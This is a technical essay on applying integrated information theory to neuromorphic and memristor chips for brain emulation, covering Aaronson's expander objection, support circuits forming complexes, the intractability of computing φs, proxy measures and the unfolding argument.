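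Training is more promising, but it gives too little control over individual junctions. Repeated stimulation can strengthen the paths between chosen electrodes, and a strong voltage can break a wire and create a new memristive link across the gap. In memory tasks, researchers have used positive and negative feedback to turn short-term changes into lasting ones. Caravelli and colleagues consider it an advantage that such networks can learn without anyone addressing single junctions, but for an emulation this is a serious drawback. With 16 electrodes, an experimenter can measure the conductance between 120 pairs. A network with a billion junctions could match all 120 target values in countless ways, most of them with the wrong internal structure.

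In a crossbar, every neuron has a crossing with every other, so an engineer can store any wiring map by setting the unwanted conductances to zero. Lee and colleagues made their connections equally strong in both directions because the proof that a Hopfield network will settle into a stable state requires this symmetry. A brain's connections are not symmetric. The same kind of array could store unequal strengths, but the network would no longer be guaranteed to settle.

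Copying the strengths would introduce some error. When He and colleagues set conductances between 0 and 150 µS, the results typically missed their targets by about 4 µS. Whether this is accurate enough depends on how much such errors change each neuron's probability of firing, which nobody has worked out for a brain map.

Size is the larger obstacle. With wires 100 nanometres apart, a single crossbar for the 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum would be 1.7 kilometres wide. At 1,000 connections per neuron, it would use only one crossing in 17 million. Engineers could instead build many small crossbars, each for a group of densely connected neurons, but these would have to be linked, and linking them with shared digital wires would bring back the problem that memristors were supposed to solve.

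## Grids and other densely connected feedback circuits

The most promising memristor networks had separate parts that fed back into one another. IIT requires physical feedback, but the pattern of that feedback and the way each unit combines its inputs matter more than the amount. Some very dense circuits have a φs of zero. Others could have a high φs while doing so little that critics take them as a refutation of the theory.

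### How wiring changes the result

Albantakis and colleagues compared six-unit networks, each with one unit on and five off. Only the connections differed, yet Φ was 7.65 for the one-way ring and 11,452 for the lattice of specialised units.

The network that sent all its traffic through one unit broke up because of degeneracy, IIT's term for many different states leading to the same next state. The network's present state therefore has many possible causes, none of them very probable. Since φs is multiplied by the probability of the favoured cause, larger sets of units score lower and only small ones qualify as complexes.

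The ring, by contrast, holds together as a whole, but it has no cross-connections, so no group of units does anything jointly. Albantakis and colleagues write that a longer ring would have the same φs, but this is exactly true only if the units copy perfectly. At the error rate they used, a ring of 100 units would have a φs of about 0.32 ibits instead of 1.74, because each extra unit adds another chance of a miscopy.

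The units in the lattice respond to their inputs in different ways, but their inputs and outputs partly overlap. Many subsets of units therefore have causes and effects of their own. This arrangement is delicate, since a small change to the lattice pushed two units out of the main complex.

Adding connections to a network can lower its integrated information (φs). Six units that each turn on when an odd number of the other five are on use all 30 possible connections and score 6 ibits under the 2023 formula. If the units keep the same wiring but each follows the majority instead, and all six are on, cutting one unit's outputs changes nothing, because every other unit still receives at least four "on" signals. The φs of the whole network is therefore zero, and so is that of every subset.

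### How large the numbers can get

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Upper bounds for integrated information*, worked out how high IIT's measures can go in a system of N two-state units. Cutting a connection can cost at most one ibit, so the number of connections limits φs:

φs ≤ N(N − 1)

The limits on the cause-effect structure grow much faster, because the structure includes subsets of units and sets of those subsets. The φ values of the distinctions add up to at most (N²/2) × 2^N, and the number of possible relations grows even faster.

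| Units | Limit on φs | Limit on the sum over distinctions | Possible relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 1,152 | about 9 × 10^18 |
| 10 | 90 | 51,200 | about 9 × 10^307 |
| 20 | 380 | about 210 million | a number with more than 315,000 digits |

Adding one unit roughly squares the number of possible relations, but the state of N binary units holds at most N bits of ordinary information. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi expect a large, densely connected lattice to have a "hyper-astronomical" Φ, and a system that breaks into small complexes to have a very low Φ. This is a conjecture about real systems, since the limits show only what is possible.

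No system of more than one unit can reach the limit for every distinction. In a row of latches that each hold their value perfectly, for example, each latch fully determines its own next state, so a group determines nothing beyond what its members already do. Each single latch gets the maximum score and every larger group gets zero. More generally, if a subset reaches its maximum effect on some units, no set that contains it or is contained in it can do the same for any of those units.

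Zaeemzadeh and Tononi also designed transition tables for systems of four to eight units. The φ values of the systems' distinctions added up to nearly as much as a tighter numerical limit allows, and the total grew roughly as 2^N, where N is the number of units. Tables with no randomness generally did better than noisy ones. Each design was optimal for only one state, and making a system score highly in many states remains an open problem. An emulation would need to score highly in many states because a brain's state changes constantly.

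Integrated information theory gives a mathematical reason to favour grids. The total φ of the relations is highest when distinctions that constrain equal numbers of units also have equal φ values. In a regular grid, many subsets have the same surroundings and so can have the same φ value, a regularity that random wiring cannot provide. However, these results apply to the structure that subsets of units specify, whether or not the whole system is a complex. A circuit can have a large total over its subsets and still have a φs of zero.

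### Aaronson's objection

If IIT rewards regular wiring, then a circuit that does something very simple might have more integrated information than a brain. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, made this argument in May 2014. He used a definition of Φ from before version 3.0, which was published that month. It divides a system into two parts, A and B, and measures how much each affects the other:

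Φ(A, B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

When a system is split into parts A and B, EI(A→B) is the uncertainty in B's next state when A's present state is random and B's is fixed. The system's Φ is the value of Φ(A, B) for the split where Φ(A, B) divided by the size of the smaller part is lowest.

His argument runs as follows:

1. Consider a device that stores the coefficients of a polynomial and replaces them with the polynomial's values at a series of points. It uses remainder arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a prime number p. DVD players use similar mathematics to correct errors.
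2. Every output depends on every coefficient. With p = 7, the coefficients 1, 2 and 3 give the outputs 6, 3 and 6. Changing the 2 to a 3 gives 0, 5 and 2.
3. Each part therefore affects the other as much as it possibly could, however one splits the device. A version with n numbers can have a Φ of (n/2) × log2(p), which is half of all the information it can hold.
4. Real gates have only a few inputs each, but this does not prevent a high Φ. Engineers can use an expander graph, a sparse network in which every group of gates connects to a larger group. Three wires per gate are enough.
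5. The device runs in one direction, but feeding its outputs back in as new inputs fixes that.
6. With n around 10^14, Φ would exceed any plausible value for the human brain. Yet the device does nothing intelligent, so a high Φ cannot be sufficient for consciousness.

Aaronson thought that 10^14 numbers would not be hard to arrange on existing computers. That would not be enough under IIT, because the theory applies to the computer's circuits and not to the polynomial they calculate. His argument therefore needs dedicated hardware, which is why the step about expander graphs matters.

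He accepts that a high Φ might still be necessary for consciousness. In his words, "The brain might be an expander, but not every expander is a brain." Anyone who agrees with him could use IIT's tests to reject hardware designs, but not to show that a design is conscious.

The objection relies on the intuition that a DVD player is less conscious than a person. Aaronson defends this intuition by comparing consciousness to temperature. If a new thermometer measured boiling water as colder than ice, people would replace the thermometer, because clear cases like these give the word "temperature" its meaning. In *What is IIT?*, the philosopher Adam Pautz (2018) lists the objection among the problems for integrated information theory, which he otherwise considers simple and elegant.

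### Tononi's conscious grid

Tononi sent Aaronson a 14-page reply, which Aaronson summarised and quoted in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted that a large expander made of XOR gates would be conscious. He added that even a flat square grid of XOR gates, which is not an expander, would be conscious. He noted that Aaronson had not used version 3.0 of the theory, but did not base his argument on this.

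A grid has a lower Φ than an expander because it is easier to cut in half. In a square grid of a million gates, a straight cut crosses only 1,000 rows, so Φ grows roughly with the square root of the number of gates. In a single line of gates, a cut crosses one link however long the line is, so Φ stays small.

Tononi's positive argument starts from the experience of looking at a blank screen. The viewer is aware of many locations at once, some to the left of others, some above others, and some farther apart than others. If experience has this structure, IIT requires a physical system with a matching structure, and Tononi thinks a grid provides one even when its gates are off.

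Albantakis and colleagues later illustrated the idea with three units in a row, a, b and c. If the system has an effect on each unit separately and another on all three together, it can distinguish the units and group them, but it cannot put them in order. If it also has effects on the pairs ab and bc, but not on ac, then b lies between the other two, and the number of relations rises from three to 17. According to IIT, this pattern of overlaps makes up the experience of order in space.

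Aaronson objected that seeing a wall feels like something, but this does not mean that being a wall does. He also asked why the same argument would not apply to a rope, since people experience points along a rope as ordered too. The later illustration with three units is also one-dimensional, so IIT cannot easily exclude the rope for having too few dimensions and has to rely on its lack of integration.

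His best reply concerns the cerebellum. Tononi counts it in IIT's favour that the theory predicts no consciousness there, as most neuroscientists already believe. But he tells critics not to rely on the equally common belief that a grid of gates is unconscious. Tononi could answer that there is clinical evidence from people with cerebellar damage but no evidence about grids. But the clinical evidence shows only that people's reported experience survives the damage, not that the cerebellum has no experience of its own.

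### Does the objection work against version 4.0?

Nobody appears to have published a version 4.0 analysis of Aaronson's large circuits, but the 2023 formula gives a mixed verdict on them.

Aaronson's polynomial device probably still scores high under version 4.0, because each of its states has exactly one predecessor and cutting any input to a unit makes that unit's next state random. Under the older definition, many splits tied for the lowest ratio, which left Φ undefined, so Aaronson changed the device to calculate half of the values twice. Version 4.0 has a rule for ties, so the device does not need this change. The altered device would score very low, because each state it reaches has an enormous number of possible predecessors.

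Error-correcting circuits also score poorly. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi tested a decoder for the (7,4) Hamming code, which protects four bits of data by storing them as seven, because earlier work had suggested it as a candidate for high integrated information. At each step, the decoder's seven units move to the nearest of 16 valid patterns. Once they are in a valid pattern, cutting one unit's outputs introduces at most one wrong bit, which the decoder corrects. The cut therefore makes no difference, and φs is zero for the whole decoder and for every subset of its units.

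The φs of Tononi's grid depends on whether each gate reads its own last state. In a 10 × 10 grid where each gate computes the XOR of only its immediate neighbours, every state that the grid can reach has 1,024 predecessors, so φs for the whole grid is below 0.1 ibits. If each gate also reads its own last state, every state has exactly one predecessor. The weakest point is then probably a diagonal line of eight gates that separates one corner from the rest, which would give a φs of about 8 ibits. In larger grids where each state has a single predecessor, φs would grow roughly with the square root of the number of gates. A slightly smaller set of gates might have a higher φs than the full grid, but checking this would take a much longer search.

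Under the 2025 formula, all these circuits would need some noise to score above zero, and the highest possible φs would then grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of units. But IIT measures the amount of consciousness by Φ, and a noisy grid that formed a complex could have a very high Φ. Aaronson's objection therefore still applies to some simple circuits, though not to all those he had in mind. IIT's proponents have not tried to avoid the objection, since they also expect lattices to have the highest Φ.

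### When the support circuits form the complex

A high Φ is not hard to achieve in principle, but it is not enough to make a system a brain emulation. A regular lattice of simple gates might achieve it while having the structure of a grid rather than of anyone's brain. The practical danger is that designers could create such a lattice by accident in the circuits that support the emulated neurons, such as those that route spikes, check for errors or keep voltages even.

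Whether this harms the emulation depends on how the neurons are connected. If a chip's neurons exchange signals only through a mesh of routing gates, and the mesh has a higher φs than any set that overlaps with it, then the mesh is the first complex. The neurons have no direct connections, so each is at most a tiny complex by itself. The chip would pass the first test and fail the second, and the problem would not show in its behaviour.

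If the neurons have their own direct wires, they could form a second complex alongside the mesh. The emulation could then be conscious, but the mesh would also be a conscious subject, which nobody had intended.

The worst case is a lattice that shares parts with the neuron circuits. IIT's exclusion rule then allows only one of the two to be a complex, however small the difference in φs. If the neurons together have a φs of 5.0 ibits and the lattice has 5.1, the neurons' complex does not exist at all, rather than being slightly less conscious. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* describes the same effect with people at a workshop. IIT implies that if they communicated so intensely that the group's integrated information exceeded that of each member, the group would become conscious and its members would no longer be conscious.

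Neurogrid may have this problem. Current spreads in both directions through its grid of dendrite circuits, so the grid could be more tightly coupled than the network of neurons it serves.

Support circuits could easily have the higher score in general. A single synapse usually changes a neuron's chance of firing only slightly, whereas a logic gate's output can depend completely on each of its inputs. The 2023 formula gives higher scores to such strong, reliable influence. The 2025 formula reduces the risk from digital support circuits more than the risk from analogue ones, which are noisier.

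The result could also change from moment to moment, because φs depends on the system's current state. A lattice might have a lower φs than the neurons in most states but a higher one in a few. The emulated person would lose consciousness whenever the chip entered one of those few states, even though the neurons kept firing as before.

Designers could reduce the risk by making support circuits one-way or by dividing them into small modules with weak links. Redundancy would also help. Engineers often build three copies of an important circuit and take a majority vote, so that a fault in one copy doesn't change the result. As in the majority network, a part whose signals make no difference adds nothing to φs. Redundancy would be harmful in the neurons themselves, where IIT requires each unit to matter to the whole.

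## How integrated information in a chip could be measured

Assessments of chips have so far relied on their wiring and on upper limits on φs, because calculating φs exactly requires the hardware's complete transition table and a search through every way of dividing the hardware up. A chip's designers can often supply the table, which nobody can do for a brain, but the search is infeasible even for a small chip.

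### Obtaining the transition table

The table can be derived from a chip's design, often in a compact form. A gate with two inputs has a table of four rows, so a circuit of 100 such gates needs only 400 rows. The joint table for the whole circuit would have about 1.3 × 10^30 rows, but software can compute any of them on demand.

Analogue chips lose part of this advantage, because engineers have to measure the mismatch in each circuit. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) show how much missing measurements can matter. They studied networks of four noisy units, each of which tends to turn on when an odd number of its inputs are on. If experimenters record only three of the units, networks with φs values from 0 to 1.13 ibits can produce identical data, and more trials do not help tell them apart. With two hidden units in a five-unit network, even long recordings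 left some networks indistinguishable, but forcing one hidden unit into a chosen state made it possible to tell them apart. A chip built for such tests would need a way to set the states of its units as well as read them.

### The size of the search

Once the table is available, four kinds of choice multiply:

| | 10 units | 20 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| States of the system | 1,024 | about 1 million | 1.3 × 10^30 |
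| Candidate sets of units | 1,023 | about 1 million | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Ways to cut the whole system | 40 million | 1.4 × 10^18 | about 10^131 |
| Ways to sort the parts into larger units | 115,975 | 5.2 × 10^13 | 4.8 × 10^115 |

The number of cuts follows from IIT's rule that each part loses its inputs, its outputs or both. If S(n, k) is the number of ways to sort n units into k parts, and cuts that sever the same connections count once, then

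cuts(n) = Σ S(n, k) × (3^k − 2^(k+1) + 2), for k from 2 to n

For four units this gives 7 × 3 + 6 × 13 + 1 × 51 = 150, and for five it gives 1,061. Both match the counts He and colleagues report. The last row of the table undercounts the choices of grain because it leaves out the possible time steps and the mappings from small parts to larger units.

To find the complex in a single state, the analyst has to test every possible way of cutting every candidate set of units. Ten units require about 117 million cuts, which would take about a tenth of a second at a billion cuts per second. Twenty units require about 6 × 10^18 cuts, which would take 190 years at the same rate. Each additional state or grain would need its own search, and unfolding the cause-effect structure is a further task.

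Researchers usually do these calculations with the PyPhi software, which Mayner, Marshall and colleagues made available in *PyPhi* (2018). *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* (Nilsen, Juel and Marshall, 2019) puts the practical limit at 10 to 12 units, though some studies have reached 20 to 30. Under the 2014 version of the theory, computing time grew as n × 53^n, so each extra unit made the calculation more than 50 times longer. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (Mayeux, 2026) still puts the limit at roughly a dozen units.

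### Ways around the search

The 117-unit computer was about ten times this limit, but its bottlenecks made the analysis possible. The formula also allows a shortcut: if at least one cut of a set loses nothing, the set's φs is zero, and the analyst can discard the set without trying the other cuts. Nilsen and colleagues similarly remove units that receive nothing from the rest of the network or send nothing to it.

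Suppose a machine of 120 units divides in this way into 12 feedback loops of ten units each, joined only by one-way paths. The analyst then has to examine 12 × 1,023, or 12,276, sets instead of about 10^36. In a network where every neuron influences every other by many routes, almost every cut makes a difference, so nearly every set has to stay in the search. Neuromorphic chips differ in this respect. TrueNorth's shared arithmetic circuit might preserve some of the shortcut, because cutting off a stored neuron that is waiting its turn makes no difference.

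A mathematical proof can also avoid the search. Mayeux considers a ring in which each unit turns on when an odd number of units are on among itself and its two clockwise neighbours. If the ring has at least eight units and their number isn't divisible by three, the whole ring is a complex in every state, because its φs is above 4 and that of every smaller set is below 4. With 40 units, all on, Φ is at least 1.8 × 10^46. The proof assistant Lean, a program that checks each inference, verified the argument.

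This is the first such proof for networks of unlimited size, but it depends on identical units, regular wiring and the absence of noise, none of which a brain emulation would have. Under the 2025 formula the ring's φs would also be zero, because the ring is perfectly predictable. PyPhi now has a setting that applies the new cap, according to *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026), so it can give the same circuit two very different scores depending on whether that setting is on.

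### The 2025 proposal

Marshall and colleagues propose two methods for applying φs to systems too large for an exact search. One searches only the states most likely to have a high φs and the cuts that appear weak from the wiring diagram. The other samples states and cuts at random and uses statistics to give a range for φs, or to test whether it is above zero.

To measure the error in these estimates, the researchers would first apply them to small networks whose φ is known. They would then work out how the error changes with network size and wiring, and extrapolate to larger networks. Earlier work had used similar shortcuts without systematically measuring their error.

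With these tools they would then analyse a neuromorphic computer:

1. Choose a small target system, as in the study of the 117-unit computer.
2. Model a neuromorphic computer that reproduces the target's behaviour, possibly using the BrainScaleS platform.
3. Build controlled randomness into both, so that the units have the alternatives that the 2025 formula requires. If a target unit errs in one step out of 20, the part of the computer that stands for it should err equally often.
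4. Search the computer for complexes at different grains.
5. Unfold the complexes and compare their cause-effect structures with the target's.

The proposal is sensible, but several steps are harder than they look. If each neuron circuit had ten two-state parts, even a four-neuron target would need 40 parts, which is far too many for an exact search. Comparing structures under every relabelling of the units takes 24 comparisons for four units and about 3.6 million for ten.

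Sampling cuts at random may also miss the one that matters. A ten-unit system has 40 million cuts, so a random sample of 100,000 has a 0.25 per cent chance of including any particular one. Using the wiring diagram to choose cuts could improve those odds, but the right cut is hardest to guess in a dense network with no obvious weak point.

Extrapolating from small networks is risky. Mayeux warns that designs whose integrated information (Φ) grows at very different rates can look almost the same at sizes small enough to calculate. He had expected the Φ of his own ring to grow much faster than it does, and discovered the mistake only while working on the proof.

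### Sudden jumps in φs

A small error in the transition table can cause a large error in φs. φs is the total loss from the cut with the smallest loss per possible connection. Suppose one cut loses 0.30 ibits over three possible connections and another loses 1.21 over 12. The first has the lower ratio, so φs is 0.30. If an error in the table raises the first loss by 1 per cent, to 0.303, the second cut has the lower ratio and φs jumps to 1.21.

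Such jumps are common. He and colleagues found 849 jumps in 400 random four-unit networks, and nearly all of them changed φs by 25 to 100 per cent. They also fitted models to simulated data. Some models predicted the transitions almost perfectly, yet 1 per cent of the fits still gave a φs value that was off by more than a fifth.

They prove that no method can estimate φs accurately everywhere near such a jump, but that experiments can still establish that φs is above a given value. In one case, about 39,000 observed transitions were typically enough to show that a four-unit network had a φs above 1.004 ibits. The 2025 proposal includes both a test of whether φs exceeds a threshold and a method that gives a range for φs, and this result favours the test. To show that a set is a complex, experimenters would still have to rule out a higher score for every overlapping set.

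The jumps may matter less for experience than for measurement. In one example, φs fell from 1.13 to 0.33 ibits while the cause-effect structure changed by only 0.02 per cent and the complex stayed the same. But if two overlapping sets had nearly equal scores, a jump could change which one was the complex.

### The closest results so far

No one appears to have published an IIT analysis of a neuromorphic chip. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues write in *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood* (2026) that nobody has carried out IIT's procedure on a realistic model of any physical system.

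The closest result concerns three simulated neurons that add up their inputs over time and fire at a threshold. Danilczuk, Pokropski and Suffczynski (2026), in *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network*, calculated Φ for them under the 2014 version of the theory. Φ was zero when the connections were very weak, because the neurons hardly affected one another, and also when they were very strong, because one neuron no longer made a difference to the others. At intermediate strengths, Φ was usually above zero, and on average it rose when the neurons retained their inputs for longer.

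Noise inside a neuron sometimes raised Φ but more often lowered it. When the researchers instead counted the noise source as a fourth unit, Φ was always zero, because nothing fed back into the source. A busy pattern of firing did not correspond to a high Φ.

Applying the same analysis to analogue chips would raise a further problem, because dividing each neuron's voltage into 100 levels would give three neurons a million joint states. Danilczuk and colleagues therefore simulated the exact voltages but recorded only whether each neuron was on or off, which hides how close each neuron is to firing. *Computing Integrated Information (Φ) in Discrete Dynamical Systems with Multi-Valued Elements* (Gomez, Mayner and colleagues, 2020) describes an extension that lets PyPhi handle units with more than two states. But allowing more states makes the search even larger, and the 2026 rules for grouping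 parts into a unit allow that unit only two states.

### Substitute measures

Because φs is so hard to calculate, researchers often measure something simpler. Barrett and colleagues argue that all the measures applied to brain data so far should be called proxies, not approximations. An approximation has a known limit on its error, as when engineers use Newton's law of gravity to plot a rocket's course. A proxy only tends to move with the quantity of interest, as a country's economic output does with its standard of living.

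Nilsen and colleagues tested both kinds of substitute on random networks of three to six units, where they could also calculate the exact Φ of the 2014 version. The best approximations had a correlation above 0.95 with the exact value. One of them assumed that the least damaging cut always separates a single unit from the rest. But these methods saved little computing time, and that assumption would fail for a chip whose least damaging cut separates two large halves.

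The proxies were cheaper and less accurate:

| Measure | What it captures | Rank correlation with a network's highest Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Signal complexity | how hard a record of the activity is to compress | 0.72 |
| Φ* | what the whole tells about its past that separate parts do not | 0.82 |
| State differentiation | how many states the network can reach from another state | 0.83 |

The proxies identified networks with a low Φ better than networks with a high Φ, so they might help to reject hardware designs. Even that use is uncertain, because the tests covered only tiny networks without noise. The researchers also calculated the proxies for each network as a whole, without looking for the complex. A chip could therefore score well because of its routing circuits while its emulated neurons lay outside the complex.

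Proxies based on recorded activity have a more basic flaw as tests of hardware, because a measure that uses only the simulated states would give the 117-unit computer and its target the same score.

### A perturbational complexity index for chips

The perturbational complexity index (PCI), which researchers calculate from the brain's response to a magnetic pulse, has the same flaw. The index is higher in a conscious brain because the response spreads further and varies more from place to place than in an unconscious brain, where it is usually local and stereotyped.

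A version of the perturbational complexity index for chips would be easy to run. An engineer could force some neuron circuits to fire, record the spikes that follow, and measure how well the record compresses. This would show whether an emulation responds like a waking brain. But an accurate simulation on an ordinary computer would give the same result, so the engineer could not use the index to tell whether the hardware met IIT's requirements.

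To test the hardware, the engineer would have to stimulate and record the physical gates. Even then, a high index would not imply a high φs. Encryption hardware can scramble data in one direction without feedback, which makes its φs zero. Its index would still be high, because changing one input bit changes about half of the output bits in a pattern that hardly compresses. Mayeux's ring has an enormous Φ, but it would respond to the same kind of change with a regular, nested pattern that compresses much better.

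Barrett and colleagues note that researchers have linked PCI to an earlier version of Φ in small logic-gate networks, but that nobody can link the two mathematically for a realistic brain model. PCI is useful in patients because researchers checked it against people who could report being awake or having dreamed. Researchers have no comparable group of machines that they already know to be conscious or unconscious.

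### The unfolding argument

Suppose that these technical problems were solved and an engineer could calculate φs for any chip. It would still be unclear whether a high φs meant that the chip was conscious. Adrien Doerig and colleagues raised a difficulty of this kind in *The unfolding argument* (2019), which they directed at IIT and other theories that base consciousness on causal structure:

1. Experiments on consciousness rely on what people report or do, which are outputs of their brains.
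2. For any network with feedback, there is a one-way network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. No experiment that relies only on inputs and outputs can tell the two networks apart.
4. Recordings of internal activity do not solve the problem, because researchers first need reports to learn which activity goes with consciousness.
5. IIT says that the network with feedback may be conscious and that the one-way network is not. If both networks' reports count as evidence, IIT is wrong. If they don't, no experiment can test what it says about the difference.

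Unfolding a network means building a new copy of its units for each time step. Each copy receives signals from the one before it and sends none back. Two units that copy each other for three steps become three layers of two units. A brain with 17 billion units that updated every 100 milliseconds would need 36,000 layers, or about 6 × 10^14 units, to run for an hour. Nobody would build this, but the argument requires only that it is possible, and IIT's proponents accept that it is in principle. *What we are is more than what we do* cites a 1965 theorem to that effect.

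He and colleagues constructed an exact example with two networks. One has four units with feedback and a φs of 0.28, and the other is a one-way chain with a φs of zero. When someone sets the input and reads the output two steps later, each possible result has the same probability in both networks, so no number of these trials can tell them apart.

Such pairs can also arise through training. The same researchers trained 30 small feedback networks on one task, and all 30 performed it perfectly. Two internal units were enough to carry the answer in ten of the networks, while 19 needed three and one needed four.

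### Replies from IIT's defenders

One reply is that the argument treats all reports alike. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) argues that healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience, while nobody has validated the reports of the one-way machine that replaces them. IIT's defenders can therefore trust human reports without trusting the same words from the machine. A critic can reply that the machine would also claim to have checked its reports, so an outside observer couldn't tell the difference.

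IIT's proponents also want to test the theory in people before applying it to machines. Marshall and colleagues argue that the more thoroughly a theory has succeeded in humans, the more it deserves trust in cases no one can check directly. Scientists reason this way about other things they cannot observe, such as the interior of the Sun. Marshall and colleagues also suggest that evolution has favoured brains in which function and experience go together. If so, human reports could be a good guide to human experience even though a machine's reports would not be.

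This is a reasonable defence of testing IIT in humans. But every human brain has feedback, so human experiments cannot show what happens when the feedback disappears and the behaviour stays the same. A rival theory could agree with IIT about every human case and still hold that the one-way machine is conscious. Choosing between the two would then depend on arguments about which one explains experience better.

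He and colleagues offer a different answer, without taking a position on whether IIT is true. Their two networks are indistinguishable from outside, but an experimenter who recorded a single internal unit could reach odds of 20 to 1 about which network was which in about 17 trials. Recording all four units would reduce that to about four trials. So it is possible to find out whether a chip has the feedback that IIT requires.

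Recordings can reveal differences in wiring, which answers the objection that experiments cannot detect them. But recordings cannot show that these differences matter for consciousness, because they do not reveal whether the system is conscious. The argument leaves functionalists in a similar position. It gives no evidence that the one-way machine is conscious, and the machine's behaviour could not confirm either functionalism or IIT.
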